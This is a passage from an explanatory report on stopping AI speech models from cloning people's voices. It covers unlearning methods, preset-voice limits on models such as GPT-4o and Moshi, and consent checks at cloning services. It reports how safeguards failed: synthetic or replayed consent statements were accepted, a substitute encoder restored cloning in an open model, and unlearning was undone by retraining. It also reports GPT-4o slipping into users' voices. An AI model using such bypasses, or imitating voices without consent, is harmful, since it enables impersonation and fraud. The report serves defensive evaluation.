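A company could avoid this problem by keeping everyone's recordings and repeating the unlearning for the whole list each time. But people who ask a company to erase their voice data presumably don't want it to keep their recordings. The processing time also grows with the list. On two large graphics processors, unlearning one person's voice took 29 hours, and unlearning a list of three took 87.5 hours.

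The researchers' alternative, called CORTIS, limits which of the model's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) can change and in which direction. It first estimates how much each parameter matters for different purposes, using a quantity called Fisher information, and gives each parameter a score:

score = (importance for forgetting the new person + ε) / (largest importance for retained speakers or for anyone already forgotten + ε)

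Here ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. Only the 30% of parameters with the highest scores can change, so the new request mostly leaves unchanged the parameters that other people's removal depends on.

CORTIS also keeps a record of the main directions in which earlier requests moved the parameters, and removes those directions from each new change. For example, suppose there were only two parameters, an earlier request had moved the model along (1, 0), and the new request called for a change of (3, 4). CORTIS would apply only (0, 4). In the real model, if the columns of a matrix U hold the earlier directions, a proposed change δ becomes

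δ − U(Uᵀδ)

The table shows how three removal requests affected cloning of the first person removed and cloning in general. The sample-guided method is an earlier technique that trains the model on a clip of the speaker to be forgotten joined to another person's speech.

| Method | First person, after request 1 | After request 2 | After request 3 | Retained speakers, after request 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
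| Original model | 0.721 | 0.721 | 0.721 | 0.649 |
| Teacher-guided | 0.164 | 0.612 | 0.603 | 0.582 |
| Sample-guided | 0.165 | 0.178 | 0.233 | 0.315 |
| CORTIS without the limit on direction | 0.162 | 0.200 | 0.334 | 0.546 |
| CORTIS | 0.162 | 0.185 | 0.172 | 0.557 |

To interpret the scores, the researchers compared 200 random pairs of genuine recordings. Excluding outliers, pairs from different people scored up to 0.32 and pairs from the same person scored at least 0.46. By that standard, CORTIS was the only method in the table that kept the first person forgotten without ruining cloning for everyone else. CORTIS took 3.5 hours to handle the third request, although the first request needs as many training steps as the older method.

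After five removal requests, none of the five people had a similarity score above 0.18. But the score for retained speakers had fallen to 0.527, from 0.602 after the first request. Although the decline was uneven, another four requests that lowered the score by the same amount would bring it to about 0.45, just below the researchers' threshold for failure. A popular service could receive that many requests in a day.

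The five people also had very different voices, with average similarities between them of at most 0.23, so the test did not include a pair of siblings or two presenters with the same style. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test whether an attacker could recover the voices, and they measured similarity only by machine.

CORTIS does not fully solve the privacy problem either. It discards the recordings but has to keep the importance estimates and directions it computed from them. The researchers reject a rival method partly because it stores a separate altered model for each person, from which someone could recover information about that person. It is an open question whether someone could also recover such information from what CORTIS stores.

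### One, fifteen and a hundred people

Lertpetchpun and colleagues tried to suppress far more voices at once. They used a different model, StyleTTS2, and LibriTTS-R, a set of restored audiobook recordings. From the training data, they chose 1, 15 or 100 speakers for the model to forget, then used 90% of each speaker's recordings for unlearning and kept 10% for testing.

StyleTTS2 contains a diffusion module, which starts from random noise and gradually turns it into a list of numbers describing the voice and style. The researchers retrained only this module, so as not to damage pronunciation. Half of the time, they replaced a retained speaker's clip with a forget speaker's clip but left the retained speaker's style as the target. The basic loss is the squared distance between the student's list of numbers and the target list:

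L₁ = ‖student − target‖²

Lertpetchpun and colleagues produced the target in two ways. In the teacher-guided version, adapted from the VoiceBox method, a fixed copy of the diffusion module (the teacher) generates it. In the encoder-guided version, StyleTTS2's style encoder produces it directly from a real recording. They think the encoder-guided target is cleaner because the teacher adds its own noise.

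Either version can include a second term, called triplet loss, that pushes the output away from a forget speaker:

L₂ = max(0, ‖student − target‖² − ‖student − forget speaker‖² + 0.3)

If the squared distances are 0.5 to the target and 0.6 to the forget speaker, this term equals 0.2, and training continues to increase the distance to the forget speaker. Once that squared distance reaches 0.9, the term is 0 and no longer affects training. The total loss is L₁ + L₂, and L₂ applies only when the clip comes from a forget speaker. *Towards Privacy-Preserving ASR* (2026) uses a related technique to hide speakers' identities inside speech recognisers.

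The researchers compared these methods with two filters that replace the reference clip and leave the model unchanged. One uses a similarity threshold of 0.86. The other is an ideal filter, which no real service could build, that always correctly identifies whether a clip comes from a speaker the model should forget.

Each table cell gives the similarity between clip and output for retained speakers, followed by the same measure for forget speakers and the AUC. In this study, AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen output for a retained speaker matches its clip better than a randomly chosen output for a forget speaker matches its own.

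| Method | 1 forget speaker | 15 forget speakers | 100 forget speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.87 / 0.88 / 0.47 | 0.87 / 0.88 / 0.51 | 0.87 / 0.88 / 0.49 |
| Teacher-guided | 0.85 / 0.77 / 0.71 | 0.81 / 0.72 / 0.66 | 0.79 / 0.78 / 0.53 |
| Teacher-guided with triplet loss | 0.85 / 0.74 / 0.74 | 0.81 / 0.74 / 0.64 | 0.78 / 0.77 / 0.51 |
| Encoder-guided | 0.88 / 0.77 / 0.79 | 0.87 / 0.74 / 0.77 | 0.83 / 0.81 / 0.57 |
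| Encoder-guided with triplet loss | 0.87 / 0.48 / 0.95 | 0.85 / 0.71 / 0.76 | 0.78 / 0.72 / 0.64 |
| Filter at 0.86 | 0.63 / 0.63 / 0.50 | 0.64 / 0.63 / 0.51 | 0.63 / 0.64 / 0.49 |
| Ideal filter | 0.87 / 0.63 / 0.90 | 0.87 / 0.63 / 0.91 | 0.87 / 0.64 / 0.91 |

The ideal filter replaces each forget speaker's clip with one from a random retained speaker, so its score of about 0.63 is a useful reference point for the similarity this network gives to two different people's voices.

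For one person, the encoder-guided method with triplet loss reduced similarity from 0.88 to 0.48, well below the level for strangers. But the word error rate for that person's voice rose from 2.72% to 7.86%, and an automatic estimate of naturalness fell from 4.27 to 3.38 out of 5. Lertpetchpun and colleagues suspect that the method moved the style numbers outside the range of natural voices, where the rest of the model had not learned to handle them. Part of the low similarity may therefore come from damaged speech. Without triplet loss, the word error rate was 3.00%, but similarity fell only to 0.77.

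With 100 people, the strongest method's AUC was only 0.64. Clones of retained speakers scored 0.78 and clones of forget speakers 0.72, so unlearning had made everyone's clones worse, and those of the forget speakers were only slightly worse than the rest. The word error rate was 5.25% for forget speakers and rose from 2.85% to 3.67% for retained speakers.

The teacher-guided method also did much less for a single person than it had on VoiceBox. The raw scores come from different networks, but each can be compared with the score for strangers. On VoiceBox, unlearning 10 people covered 87% of the distance from a clone to a stranger. On StyleTTS2, unlearning one person covered 44%:

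(0.88 − 0.77) / (0.88 − 0.63) = 44%

Lee and colleagues got a similar result when they rebuilt the method for F5-TTS. After 430 hours of training on two graphics processors, similarity had fallen only from 0.657 to 0.510 for the speakers they were trying to remove, and from 0.678 to 0.549 for other people. A good result on one model is therefore weak evidence that a method will work on another.

### People outside the training data

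Most people who ask for protection will probably not know whether a model's training data included them. Lertpetchpun and colleagues found that the voices of people outside the training data are easier to suppress. They base this on the AUC of the best retrained model. With one person on the list, it was 0.99 for outsiders and 0.95 for training speakers. With fifteen, it was 0.81 and 0.77.

Those higher figures came with more word errors. The method with the best AUC had a word error rate of 18% when it suppressed the fifteen outsiders, compared with about 4% when it suppressed fifteen training speakers. The encoder-guided method without triplet loss kept the speech clear, and its AUC was nearly the same for both groups, at 0.78 for outsiders and 0.77 for training speakers. The teacher-guided method showed a larger difference, with 0.76 for outsiders and 0.66 for training speakers. Being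 in the training data may make a voice harder to remove, but how much harder seems to depend on the method.

Kim and colleagues also tested one person from outside VoiceBox's training data, and the similarity score for that person's voice fell from 0.678 to 0.186. To remove such a person this way, the company must first obtain recordings of them.

### Moving away from one person and towards another

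Triplet loss has another difficulty when the list of voices to avoid is long. Pushing the model's output away from one voice can move it toward another on the list, and correcting for the second can push it back toward the first. With only two voices to avoid, the output has plenty of room to move elsewhere, but with 100 similar voices, nearly every move away from one brings it closer to another.

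Lertpetchpun and colleagues looked for this effect by comparing each output with all the other speakers the model was meant to forget and recording the closest match. The closest match averaged 0.91 with 15 speakers to forget and between 0.91 and 0.95 with 100, depending on the retraining method. They interpret these figures as a leak of protected identities, which remains an unsolved problem in their view.

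Their ideal filter suggests a less alarming explanation, which is that almost any natural voice seems close to someone on a long list when compared on this network. The filter always uses the clip of a retained speaker, yet its closest matches averaged 0.91 with 15 people and 0.94 with 100. The measure therefore cannot separate a leak from an ordinary resemblance, so the figures do not show that the retrained models leaked a particular protected person's voice. A listening test with people who know the speakers would be a better way to find out.

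The approaches also differ in whose voice replaces the protected one. VoiceBox's teacher produces a random voice, but the StyleTTS2 methods and both filters aim for the styles of real retained speakers. A developer who used those methods or filters in a product would need those speakers' consent too.

### What went wrong with the 0.86 filter

The simple filter compares a reference clip with every recording of every forget speaker. If any similarity score exceeds the network's default threshold of 0.86, the filter discards the clip and draws random clips from retained speakers until it finds one that scores below 0.86 against all of those recordings.

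It did reduce similarity for the single forget speaker from 0.88 to 0.63. But similarity for retained speakers fell from 0.87 to 0.63 as well, which suggests that the filter was replacing acceptable clips too. A rough calculation shows how many. If a replaced clip scores 0.63 on average and an untouched one scores 0.87, then with 15 forget speakers, where retained speakers averaged 0.64, the share replaced was about

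(0.87 − 0.64) / (0.87 − 0.63) = 96%

The same calculation gives about 100% with either one or 100 forget speakers. A customer of such a service would almost always get somebody else's voice.

The default threshold was evidently too low for these recordings. Checking against every recording made the problem worse, because a single chance match was enough to reject a clip. Averaging each person's recordings and setting the threshold on suitable test data would probably have helped, but the researchers tested only the default. The ideal filter's AUC of about 0.9 shows how much a service could gain from better recognition. Unlike the retraining methods, the ideal filter did not get worse as the list grew.

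### Steering the model during use

Lee and colleagues' method, TruS, also depends on recognising the person, but it changes the model's internal signals and leaves the clip in place. They built it for F5-TTS, which generates speech by gradually refining random noise.

They first run the model on clips from 30 retained speakers and average its internal signals at each layer and each step of refinement. When a clip from someone on the opt-out list arrives, TruS subtracts this average from the person's signals. The difference, scaled to length 1, gives a direction S that represents what is distinctive about the speaker. TruS then reduces the part of the signal x that lies along S:

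new x = x − 1.2 × (x · S) × S

A factor of 1 would remove that part completely, and 1.2 goes slightly further. TruS does not steer the layers where the speaker is already closest to the average. Steering every layer would have lowered similarity from 0.477 to 0.462 but raised the word error rate from 3.25% to 3.71%.

Steering requires no training and works with a single recording of the person. It reduced the similarity between cloned and real voices from 0.657 to 0.477 for 10 people in the training data, and from 0.668 to 0.488 for 10 people who were not. For the second group, the word error rate rose from 2.03% to 3.26%. In a separate test with emotional speech, steering preserved the emotion almost perfectly, but the unsteered clones' similarity to the speakers was only 0.217, so there was little resemblance to remove.

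At a similarity score of 0.48, the generated voice still considerably resembles the speaker's. Teacher-guided unlearning reached 0.169 on VoiceBox. The two scores may come from different verification networks, but the relative drop was also much larger with teacher-guided unlearning. Lee and colleagues report no listening test, so it's unclear whether a friend of the speaker would still recognise the voice.

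TruS relies on a stored collection of embeddings to determine when to steer. Lee and colleagues say that performance does not drop for retained speakers, but they reuse the original model's scores for those speakers, which assumes that steering never switches on for the wrong person. The 0.86 filter shows that this assumption can fail badly. A service that can reliably recognise a protected person's clip could also refuse the request, which would protect that person better than partly disguising their voice.

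### Choosing a method for a service or a download

The methods differ most in what they cost and in whether they survive outside the developer's own servers.

| Method | Cost | People outside the training data | Most people tested | In downloaded weights | Listening test | Recovery test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting and retraining | A full training run | Cannot help them | 10 | Remains, but so does cloning from a clip | None | None |
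| Teacher-guided, VoiceBox | About 29 hours per request | Worked for one person | 10 at once | Remains until further training | 25 listeners | Voices returned with 15 minutes each, but not with 1 minute |
| CORTIS | 3.5 hours for the third request | Not tested | 5 in sequence | Remains, durability unknown | None | None |
| Encoder-guided with triplet loss | 60,000 training steps | Better separation, but garbled speech | 100, with weak separation | Remains, durability unknown | None | None |
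| TruS | No training | Partly worked for 10 people | 10 | Users can leave it out | None | None |

A company that runs the model on its own servers has little reason to start with unlearning, because it can check reference clips before cloning and update its list of blocked voices the same day someone complains. Unlearning could be a second layer for a small number of people at high risk, such as a head of state, because it still works when the check fails to recognise a clip.

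For a model with open weights, unlearning is the only method in the table that can resist cloning from a clip after release. Before relying on it, the developer should try to undo it by training the model on short recordings of the forget speakers and, in a separate test, on recordings of unrelated people. Training on unrelated people was enough to undo teacher-guided unlearning. The developer should then play the resulting speech to people who know the forget speakers. Even if the model passes, it protects those speakers only from cloning with that model, since anyone can download a different open model.

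## Restricting a model to preset voices

Many companies allow a model to use only a handful of preset voices. Unlike speaker unlearning, which starts from a list of people whose voices the model must not produce, this approach protects people who have never heard of the product and would not think to opt out. But a model that can speak in ten preset voices can usually speak in many others, and the developer has to keep it from doing so.

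### How OpenAI restricted GPT-4o

GPT-4o, a speech-to-speech model from 2024, is the best-documented example. OpenAI set the voice of the reply by putting a sample of the chosen preset in the system message, the instructions that come before the conversation. The sample worked like a reference clip, except that OpenAI chose it.

OpenAI then trained the model to match the voice sample in the system message. During post-training, the stage that teaches a model how to behave in conversation, every example of an ideal spoken reply used that voice, even though the users in the training data had many different voices. In the finished product, people could pick a preset voice but could not upload a clip, and a separate classifier stopped the conversation if it detected that the model's voice did not match the chosen preset.

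OpenAI recruited more than 100 outside testers, who together spoke 45 languages. In one clip from the tests, GPT-4o suddenly says "No!" and then continues the sentence in a voice similar to the tester's. OpenAI called such imitation rare but gave no rate.

It did find that some of the cases followed very short, often inaudible messages from the user. These messages came from coughs or heavy background noise, for example when people used the assistant hands-free in a car. Spoken conversations also have more turns than typed ones, and more of those turns are cut off or garbled.

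OpenAI does not explain why such messages would make the voice change. One plausible reason is that the model predicts what audio comes next. It would probably follow a complete question with an answer in the assistant's voice. After half a second of road noise, it is less clear that the user has finished, so the model becomes more likely to continue the user's sentence in the user's voice.

### Why training does not remove the ability

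Even after this training, OpenAI listed unintentional voice generation as a weakness of the model. More training of the same kind would probably make it rarer but not eliminate it. The model uses the same ability, picking up a voice from its context, to follow the approved sample and to copy the user. Removing that ability would also stop the model from following the approved sample, so training mostly changes which recording it follows.

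Testing a model only without prompts can greatly understate how well it remembers its training data. Researchers at Kyutai, the Paris laboratory that built Moshi, looked for the 16-second passage that occurred most often in the model's training data. According to the technical report, *Moshi* (2024), an early version reproduced that passage exactly in 0.19% of its unprompted generations. When the researchers supplied the first three seconds, it did so in 98.4% of generations at the same randomness setting.

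A version of Moshi trained further for conversation never reproduced the passage in 1,000 attempts, but the researchers warn that more training could override this. Removing repeated passages before training gave a firmer result, with no exact copies even from the three-second prompt. This works for memorised recordings but would not help with a user's voice, which the model picks up during the conversation.

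A low failure rate can also affect many users of a large service. Suppose an assistant slips into the user's voice in 1 of every 100,000 turns, and a conversation has 20 turns. This would happen in about 1 conversation in 5,000, or about 2,000 conversations a day for a service that handles 10 million. A test of a few thousand turns would most likely find no cases.

### Measurements of drift

Kyutai also measured how often Moshi's voice moved towards the other speaker's. It generated 100 hours of conversation between Moshi and a second synthetic speaker, then compared the speaker embedding of each stretch of Moshi's speech with those of Moshi's first stretch and the other speaker's first stretch. It excluded stretches that began in the first 15 seconds to avoid comparing Moshi's first stretch with itself.

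Moshi's speech was closer to its own reference in 10,249 cases (98.7%) and closer to the other speaker in 133 (1.3%), or about once every 45 minutes of conversation. This is a rough measure of copying, because a short or distorted stretch of speech can be closer to the other speaker's reference without sounding like that person, and Moshi's voice could have moved almost halfway towards the other speaker and still have been closer to its own reference.

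The researchers found no sign that the voice got worse over time. Of the speech that began 20 to 25 seconds into the conversation, 98.4% was closer to Moshi's own reference, compared with 99.3% of the speech that began at 40 to 45 seconds. They concluded that training with one consistent voice for the assistant is enough to make it robust. This seems too confident, because about 97% of the measured speech began between 20 and 45 seconds in, while Moshi can keep up a conversation for five minutes. The conversation partner was also synthetic, so the test did not include sounds such as coughing or car noise.

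A newer test shows that a preset voice can drift towards the voice of someone other than the user. *Reproducing the Speech Labels of Qwen3-Omni's Talker* (Chen, 2026) used an open model that answers speech with speech. Chen trained it on two new speakers, one Chinese and one English, with about 23 minutes of recordings each, and asked it 20 questions in each language.

The English voice was almost perfectly consistent across answers to text questions, with a similarity of 0.995. Its similarity to those answers fell to 0.81 when the questions were spoken in English, and the voice moved towards the Chinese speaker's. Chen suspects that, with only one speaker per language, the model had learned to connect a voice with the language of the prompt more than with the speaker's label. The recommended fix is to train on at least two speakers of each gender in every language.

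Chen had put the new speakers in the places of two existing presets, Chelsie and Aiden, so another side effect of the training was that users who selected those names heard the new people. Because a preset's name does not guarantee whose voice users will hear, a developer who adds or changes one voice has to test all the others again.

Google DeepMind (2026) warns in a model card that voices in Gemini 3.5 Live Translate, a speech translation model, may shift after long pauses. Another version of the card, *Gemini 3.5 Audio Model Card*, adds that the voices may change gender. Neither version reports how often these changes occur.

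There is little independent evidence about Google's presets. In a forum post titled *Gemini 3.1 Flash TTS Preview*, a developer complained that one preset sometimes sounded like a different speaker from one request to the next. The developer was using the model through an intermediary's software, however, which may have caused the problem. ExtendsClass, a website for programmers, generated ten clips for every combination of 30 Gemini presets, three models and six languages. It found that the older Gemini 2.5 Flash kept its voices more consistent than Gemini 2.5 Pro.

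A voice can also change gradually within one passage. *A Novel Automatic Framework for Speaker Drift Detection in Synthesized Speech* (2026) describes a method that scores overlapping segments of a recording against each other, then uses a language model to assess from the scores whether the speaker seems to have changed. This drift is less alarming than an imitation of the user, but it can produce a voice that no actor agreed to and that nobody compared with real people's voices.

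### Presets among other options in 2026

GPT-4o's users could use only the preset voices. Companies now tend to offer presets by default and let at least some customers use other voices. OpenAI lists 13 built-in voices for its text-to-speech service. For GPT-Live, it also lets any business or programmer that uses its models create up to 100 voices from written descriptions. Only customers OpenAI considers eligible can create voices from a recording, and they must provide recorded consent.

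Google has also moved beyond preset voices. In its guide to the Gemini 2.5 speech models, it told customers to choose from a list of prebuilt voices. For Gemini 3.8, Google's *Text-to-speech generation (TTS)* describes a larger library, voices that customers design and replicas of recorded voices. xAI, the developer of Grok, lets customers upload a voice sample and keeps the resulting voice private to their team. It offers this only in the United States and excludes Illinois, possibly because of that state's law on voiceprints.

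OpenAI's testers examined the GPT-Live models without the product's filters, so the good behaviour they found on voice cloning did not depend on a classifier. However, the company does not mention accidental drift or say whether anyone tested the models with coughs and traffic noise.

Voices made from a description raise a different problem, because they are not based on a particular actor. OpenAI tells customers to describe qualities such as pitch, accent and texture, and not to ask for an imitation of a named person or fictional character. It also warns that the voices may not be unique. A customer could follow these rules and still get a voice that sounds like a well-known presenter.

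If the presenter complained, nobody could respond, as Google does to David Greene, that the voice belongs to a hired actor who naturally speaks that way. The best evidence of the customer's intentions would be the written description, which OpenAI returns with the voice and advises customers to keep. A generic description, such as "a warm adult voice with a mid-range pitch", would help the customer, unlike one that listed a particular broadcaster's habits.

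### Open models without the voice encoder

A company that releases open weights cannot rely on a menu of preset voices, because users can alter the software around the model. Some developers have instead withheld the encoder that converts a recording into numbers the model can use. They publish these numbers for a few approved voices, so a user with a recording of someone else has no direct way to convert it.

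Kyutai TTS takes its voice from a ten-second sample, but Kyutai (2025) limited users to a repository of several hundred voices, many of them from public research recordings. It wanted to prevent abuse and ensure that voices were cloned only with consent. Kyutai preferred this restriction to a watermark because it thought users could easily switch off a watermark in an open model.

Mistral, a French AI company, made a similar choice for Voxtral TTS in 2026. The downloadable version has 20 preset voices, according to Mistral AI's *Voxtral 4B TTS 2603*. vLLM's guide to running the model, also titled *Voxtral 4B TTS 2603*, says that the software stops with an error if a user supplies a reference clip, because the encoder is missing. Mistral offers cloning from three seconds of speech on its own servers. Customers can customise voices only there, according to Slator's *Mistral Completes Voxtral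 Speech Stack With Launch of Text-to-Speech Model*, so leaving out the encoder serves Mistral's business as well as safety.

Qwen3-Omni provides the best evidence on whether outsiders can replace a withheld encoder. Its developers published the model without the encoder that had prepared its training audio, which outsiders needed to teach it new voices. Programmers worked out that a publicly available encoder could be used instead, and Chen confirmed the match. A few minutes of someone's speech is now enough to add that person's voice. The Qwen encoder did a somewhat different job from the ones Kyutai and Mistral withheld, and the Qwen developers may not have left it out as a safeguard. But the case shows the general weakness of withholding an encoder, which removes the usual way of requesting other voices but leaves the model able to produce them.

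Kyutai's restriction also lost much of its value because the same laboratory released a newer model, Pocket TTS, that runs on an ordinary computer processor. Kyutai tells users that they can clone a voice from any audio sample when they run Pocket TTS themselves, so anyone whom the earlier restriction stopped can download this model instead. Mistral's model was also short-lived, and Mistral AI's *Voxtral TTS* has advised developers to use a successor since October 31, 2026.

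Withholding an encoder still stops people who would try cloning a voice if it took one click but would not train a model to do it. It does not protect the people whose voices are in the published collection, because anyone can make those voices say anything and the developer can't take the files back.

### Choosing a preset voice

Restricting a model to preset voices protects the public only if the presets do not sound like people who never agreed to the use of their voices. The casting brief should therefore describe the voice without naming anyone, using the terms that OpenAI suggests for written descriptions, such as apparent age, pitch, pace and roughness. The developer should keep the brief, the auditions and the reasons for the final choice. If someone later claims that the company wanted an imitation, these records will be the best evidence of what it asked for.

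The developer also needs to record where each voice came from. Kyutai's voice repository lists a source and licence for its voices, which include characters performed by the actor Alba MacKenna and readings from LibriVox, a collection of audiobooks read by volunteers. A licence to copy a recording may not cover synthesising the speaker's voice, as the Beijing audiobook judgment showed.

The contract should therefore state that the recordings will produce a synthetic voice that can say words the actor never read. It should also cover:

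- the products, languages and later models in which the voice may appear;
- whether customers may use it in their own products, including advertisements;
- subjects the voice must not speak about, such as elections;
- how long the permission lasts and what happens to the recordings and embeddings afterwards.

Kyutai's *Privacy Policy* for voice donors lets them agree to the use of their recordings for training, to the publication of their recordings and embeddings, or to both. The distinction matters because a company can stop using a recording but can't recall an embedding that thousands of people have downloaded. A voice's licence can also restrict the whole product. Mistral's preset recordings are licensed for non-commercial use only, so the entire downloadable model is too.

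Before release, the developer should compare the preset with well-known people, using speech from the finished model rather than the actor's studio recordings, because the model may have changed the voice. A low similarity threshold is useful for this check. With the invented error rates used earlier, a threshold of 0.56 would produce about 49 chance matches in a list of 10,000 public figures, which is too many for an automatic block but few enough for staff to listen to. Staff should also add anyone the voice reminds them of, since embeddings largely miss rhythm and accent.

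For each remaining name, the developer plays clips of the preset to listeners who know that person's voice. A panel of 60 could rule out only a recognition rate above 5%, as calculated earlier. Ruling out a rate above 1% takes 300 listeners, and each public figure may need a different group. Most developers will be able to afford this for only the few closest matches. The clips should include laughter, excitement and every language the product supports, because a preset that resembles nobody in a calm English sentence may resemble someone when it is laughing, excited or speaking another language.

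Providers should have a plan for withdrawing a voice before the first complaint. The plan should specify who can suspend a voice and what evidence is enough to do so, such as a certain number of users independently naming the same public figure. It should also include an approved replacement voice. In OpenAI's system, an application that requests a deleted or revoked voice can get an error, so a customer's assistant would go silent without a substitute.

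If a developer trained a model on thousands of replies in a preset voice, the model may still produce that voice after the developer removes the preset from the menu. The next version may do so too if it uses the same training data. The developer should remove those examples from the data and keep checking for the withdrawn voice.

### What the restriction costs

The restriction is a modest inconvenience for most users. They can choose from perhaps a dozen voices, which may not include their own accent or work equally well in their language. OpenAI describes its 13 text-to-speech voices as optimised for English. Businesses that want a recognisable voice of their own have to qualify for an exception.

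People who are losing their speech, for example to motor neurone disease, mainly want the technology to reproduce their own voice, which the restriction prevents. A preset, however natural, would make them sound like a stranger to their families. Exceptions for eligible customers may not reach them. OpenAI, for example, presents its custom voices as a tool for companies that want a distinctive brand, and tells interested customers to contact its sales team.

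The consent procedure is another obstacle. OpenAI will clone a voice from a recording only if the speaker also reads a fixed sentence aloud, exactly as scripted. Someone who has already lost their speech cannot do this, even if they have hours of old home videos and can consent in writing.

Pocket TTS would accept one of those videos and run on the patient's computer, without sending anything to a company. It would also accept a video of anyone else, so a developer who publishes such a model cannot help the patient without also helping an impersonator. A hosted service can at least ask for evidence of who is making the request and whose voice is in the clip.

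## Checking consent when users may clone a voice

Services that let customers clone a voice ask for very different evidence that the speaker agreed. Some only have the customer tick a box. This gives the company a reason to close a lying customer's account, but it doesn't show whether the speaker agreed, because an impersonator can tick the box too. Others have the speaker read a statement aloud and use software to compare that voice with the reference clip.

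### The steps of a full check

A thorough service would take seven steps before and after it makes a clone.

1. **Identify the account holder.** Anyone can open an email account under a false name, whereas a bank card or identity document gives investigators someone to trace. The account holder may not be the speaker.
2. **Give the speaker a fresh statement to read.** If software writes a new sentence for each request, an old recording of the speaker is very unlikely to contain it. The sentence should name the company that will use the voice and the purpose.
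3. **Confirm the words.** A speech recogniser transcribes the recording and compares the transcript with the sentence.
4. **Match the speaker.** Speaker verification software compares the statement with the reference clip.
5. **Check that the speech is live.** A liveness check looks for evidence that a person is talking into the microphone at that moment. The service can set a short time limit, refuse uploaded files and search the sound for traces of a loudspeaker or a speech synthesiser.
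6. **Store the permission.** The record should hold the recording, the sentence, the date, the agreed uses, and the speaker's name and contact details.
7. **Allow withdrawal.** The speaker needs a way to have the clone switched off without relying on the customer.

The third and fourth steps are both necessary. The word check alone would accept a statement from someone other than the person in the clip, and the speaker match alone would accept a recording in which that person never mentions cloning.

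*Voice Cloning with Consent* (2025), from Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, proposes a design that combines several of these steps. In its demonstration, a language model writes two short sentences for the speaker to read aloud. One gives consent and names the cloning model, and the other mentions an everyday subject, such as the weather, to supply a wider range of speech sounds. Once a speech recogniser has confirmed the words, the system clones the voice from that recording. It does not need to check that the consenting speaker matches the voice in the reference clip, because the two recordings are the same. A developer who changed the code to accept other recordings, which Hugging Face suggests as an option, would have to add that check.

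Hugging Face recommends recording the consent sentence directly from a microphone, but acknowledges that someone could still generate it with another text-to-speech system. Anyone running an open model can also easily leave out the consent check, as they can any other filter around the model.

### What the companies require

ElevenLabs offers two levels of voice cloning. For an instant clone, the customer uploads or records audio and confirms having the right and consent to use the voice (ElevenLabs' *Instant Voice Cloning*). A professional clone requires at least 30 minutes of audio and a test called Voice Captcha, in which the customer reads lines into a computer microphone. ElevenLabs' *Clone your voice in every language, in minutes* says the test confirms that the audio matches the customer's own voice. Customers who run out of attempts can wait 24 hours or ask support staff for a reset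 (ElevenLabs' *What can I do if I failed to verify my Professional Voice*). They can also submit documents for manual verification (ElevenLabs' *Request PVC manual verification*), which might help someone who can no longer read a sentence aloud.

ElevenLabs applies its stronger check to professional cloning, which copies a voice more faithfully. An impersonator is more likely to want instant cloning, since it needs only about a minute of speech. ElevenLabs' *Instant vs professional voice cloning* presents explicit consent and voice verification as requirements for cloning in general, which is hard to reconcile with the company's instructions for instant clones.

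For its personal voice service, Microsoft requires speakers to record a statement giving their name and the name of the company that will use the voice. Microsoft uses the statement to verify that the same person speaks in the other recordings. Customers can record the statement in Microsoft's web portal or upload an existing file. Microsoft also restricts access to eligible customers with approved uses.

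People whose voices are cloned with Google's tool must read a consent statement that customers cannot change. Google Cloud's *Chirp 3: Instant Custom Voice* limits the statement and the reference clip to ten seconds each, but does not mention comparing the two voices. Google may compare them anyway, since it tells customers to record both in the same surroundings, which would make a comparison more reliable. Google Cloud's *Voice cloning* lists the feature as restricted access.

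OpenAI uses the same English consent sentence as Google, but with OpenAI's name. It rejects a sample if the speaker does not match the consent recording. An eligible organisation can create up to 20 voices from recordings, and can reuse one consent recording for several attempts with the same speaker.

A speech recogniser can easily check a fixed sentence in many languages, but someone who obtains one recording of it can submit that recording again. The sentence also gives permission to Google or OpenAI without naming the customer or the purpose. Microsoft's version at least names the customer, so a recording made for one company should not work for another.

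| Service | Evidence of consent | Speaker match | How the statement arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| ElevenLabs, instant | Customer's confirmation | None in the instructions | No statement |
| ElevenLabs, professional | Lines read aloud | Yes | Microphone |
| Microsoft personal voice | Statement naming speaker and company | Yes | Microphone or uploaded file |
| Google Instant Custom Voice | Fixed sentence | Not mentioned | Audio file |
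| OpenAI | Fixed sentence | Yes | Audio file |
| Hugging Face demonstration | Fresh sentence naming the model | Not needed | Microphone |

The Microsoft, Google and OpenAI guides describe no liveness check. xAI's *Custom Voices* describes transcribing a spoken phrase in real time and then comparing speaker embeddings. xAI promises customers that they cannot clone an existing recording or someone else's voice, but no speaker match is reliable enough to justify such an unqualified promise. The promise also may not cover every customer, because xAI lets enterprise customers create a voice by sending a clip of up to two minutes, and its example request contains no consent recording.

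### Politicians' voices in 2024

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, ran an early outside test of these products in May 2024 for its report *Attack of the Voice Clones* (2024). Researchers chose the six most visited cloning tools and eight politicians from the United States, Britain and the European Union. They took about two minutes of speech from one public video of each politician, then tried to generate five false statements in each voice, such as a warning not to vote because of bomb threats. They counted a clip as a safety failure if at least two researchers agreed that it could mislead people.

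| Tool | Spoken statement required | Convincing clips | Blocked | Unconvincing clips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speechify | No | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| PlayHT | No | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| ElevenLabs | No | 14 | 25 | 1 |
| Invideo AI | Yes | 38 | 0 | 2 |
| Descript | Yes | 34 | 0 | 6 |
| Veed | Yes | 27 | 0 | 13 |

Of the 240 attempts, 193 (80%) produced a convincing fake. The three tools that required a spoken statement produced one in a slightly higher share of attempts (99 of 120) than the three that did not (94 of 120). The researchers had supplied synthetic statements, and none of the three tools rejected them. The other 21 clips from these tools failed only because they sounded wrong.

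ElevenLabs did best, but not because of its consent procedure. It blocked the voices of all five American and British politicians but none of the three from the EU, which suggests that it was comparing uploads with a list of protected people.

The total of 240 counts five sentences for each voice, but a service checks consent when it creates the voice, so the test covered only 48 combinations of tool and politician. The researchers also knew whose voice they were listening to, which may have made the clips seem more convincing. Neither problem affects the finding that the statement checks accepted synthetic speech. All six products may have changed since the test, so the figures are a poor guide to what they allow now.

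### Consumer Reports in 2025 and a retest in 2026

In March 2025 Consumer Reports, an American consumer organisation, published a review of Descript, ElevenLabs, Lovo, PlayHT, Resemble AI and Speechify. Its staff tried to clone an employee's voice from existing audio. IT Brew's *Popular AI voice cloning softwares lack proper safeguards against misuse* (2025) reports that ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo asked only for a ticked box or a similar assurance.

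The other two did somewhat better. Resemble AI required a recording made in real time, but the testers got past this with replayed audio, according to NBC Miami. Descript required a specific consent statement, which was harder to fake without another cloning service. The campaigners had found a year earlier that Descript's check could be beaten with such a service.

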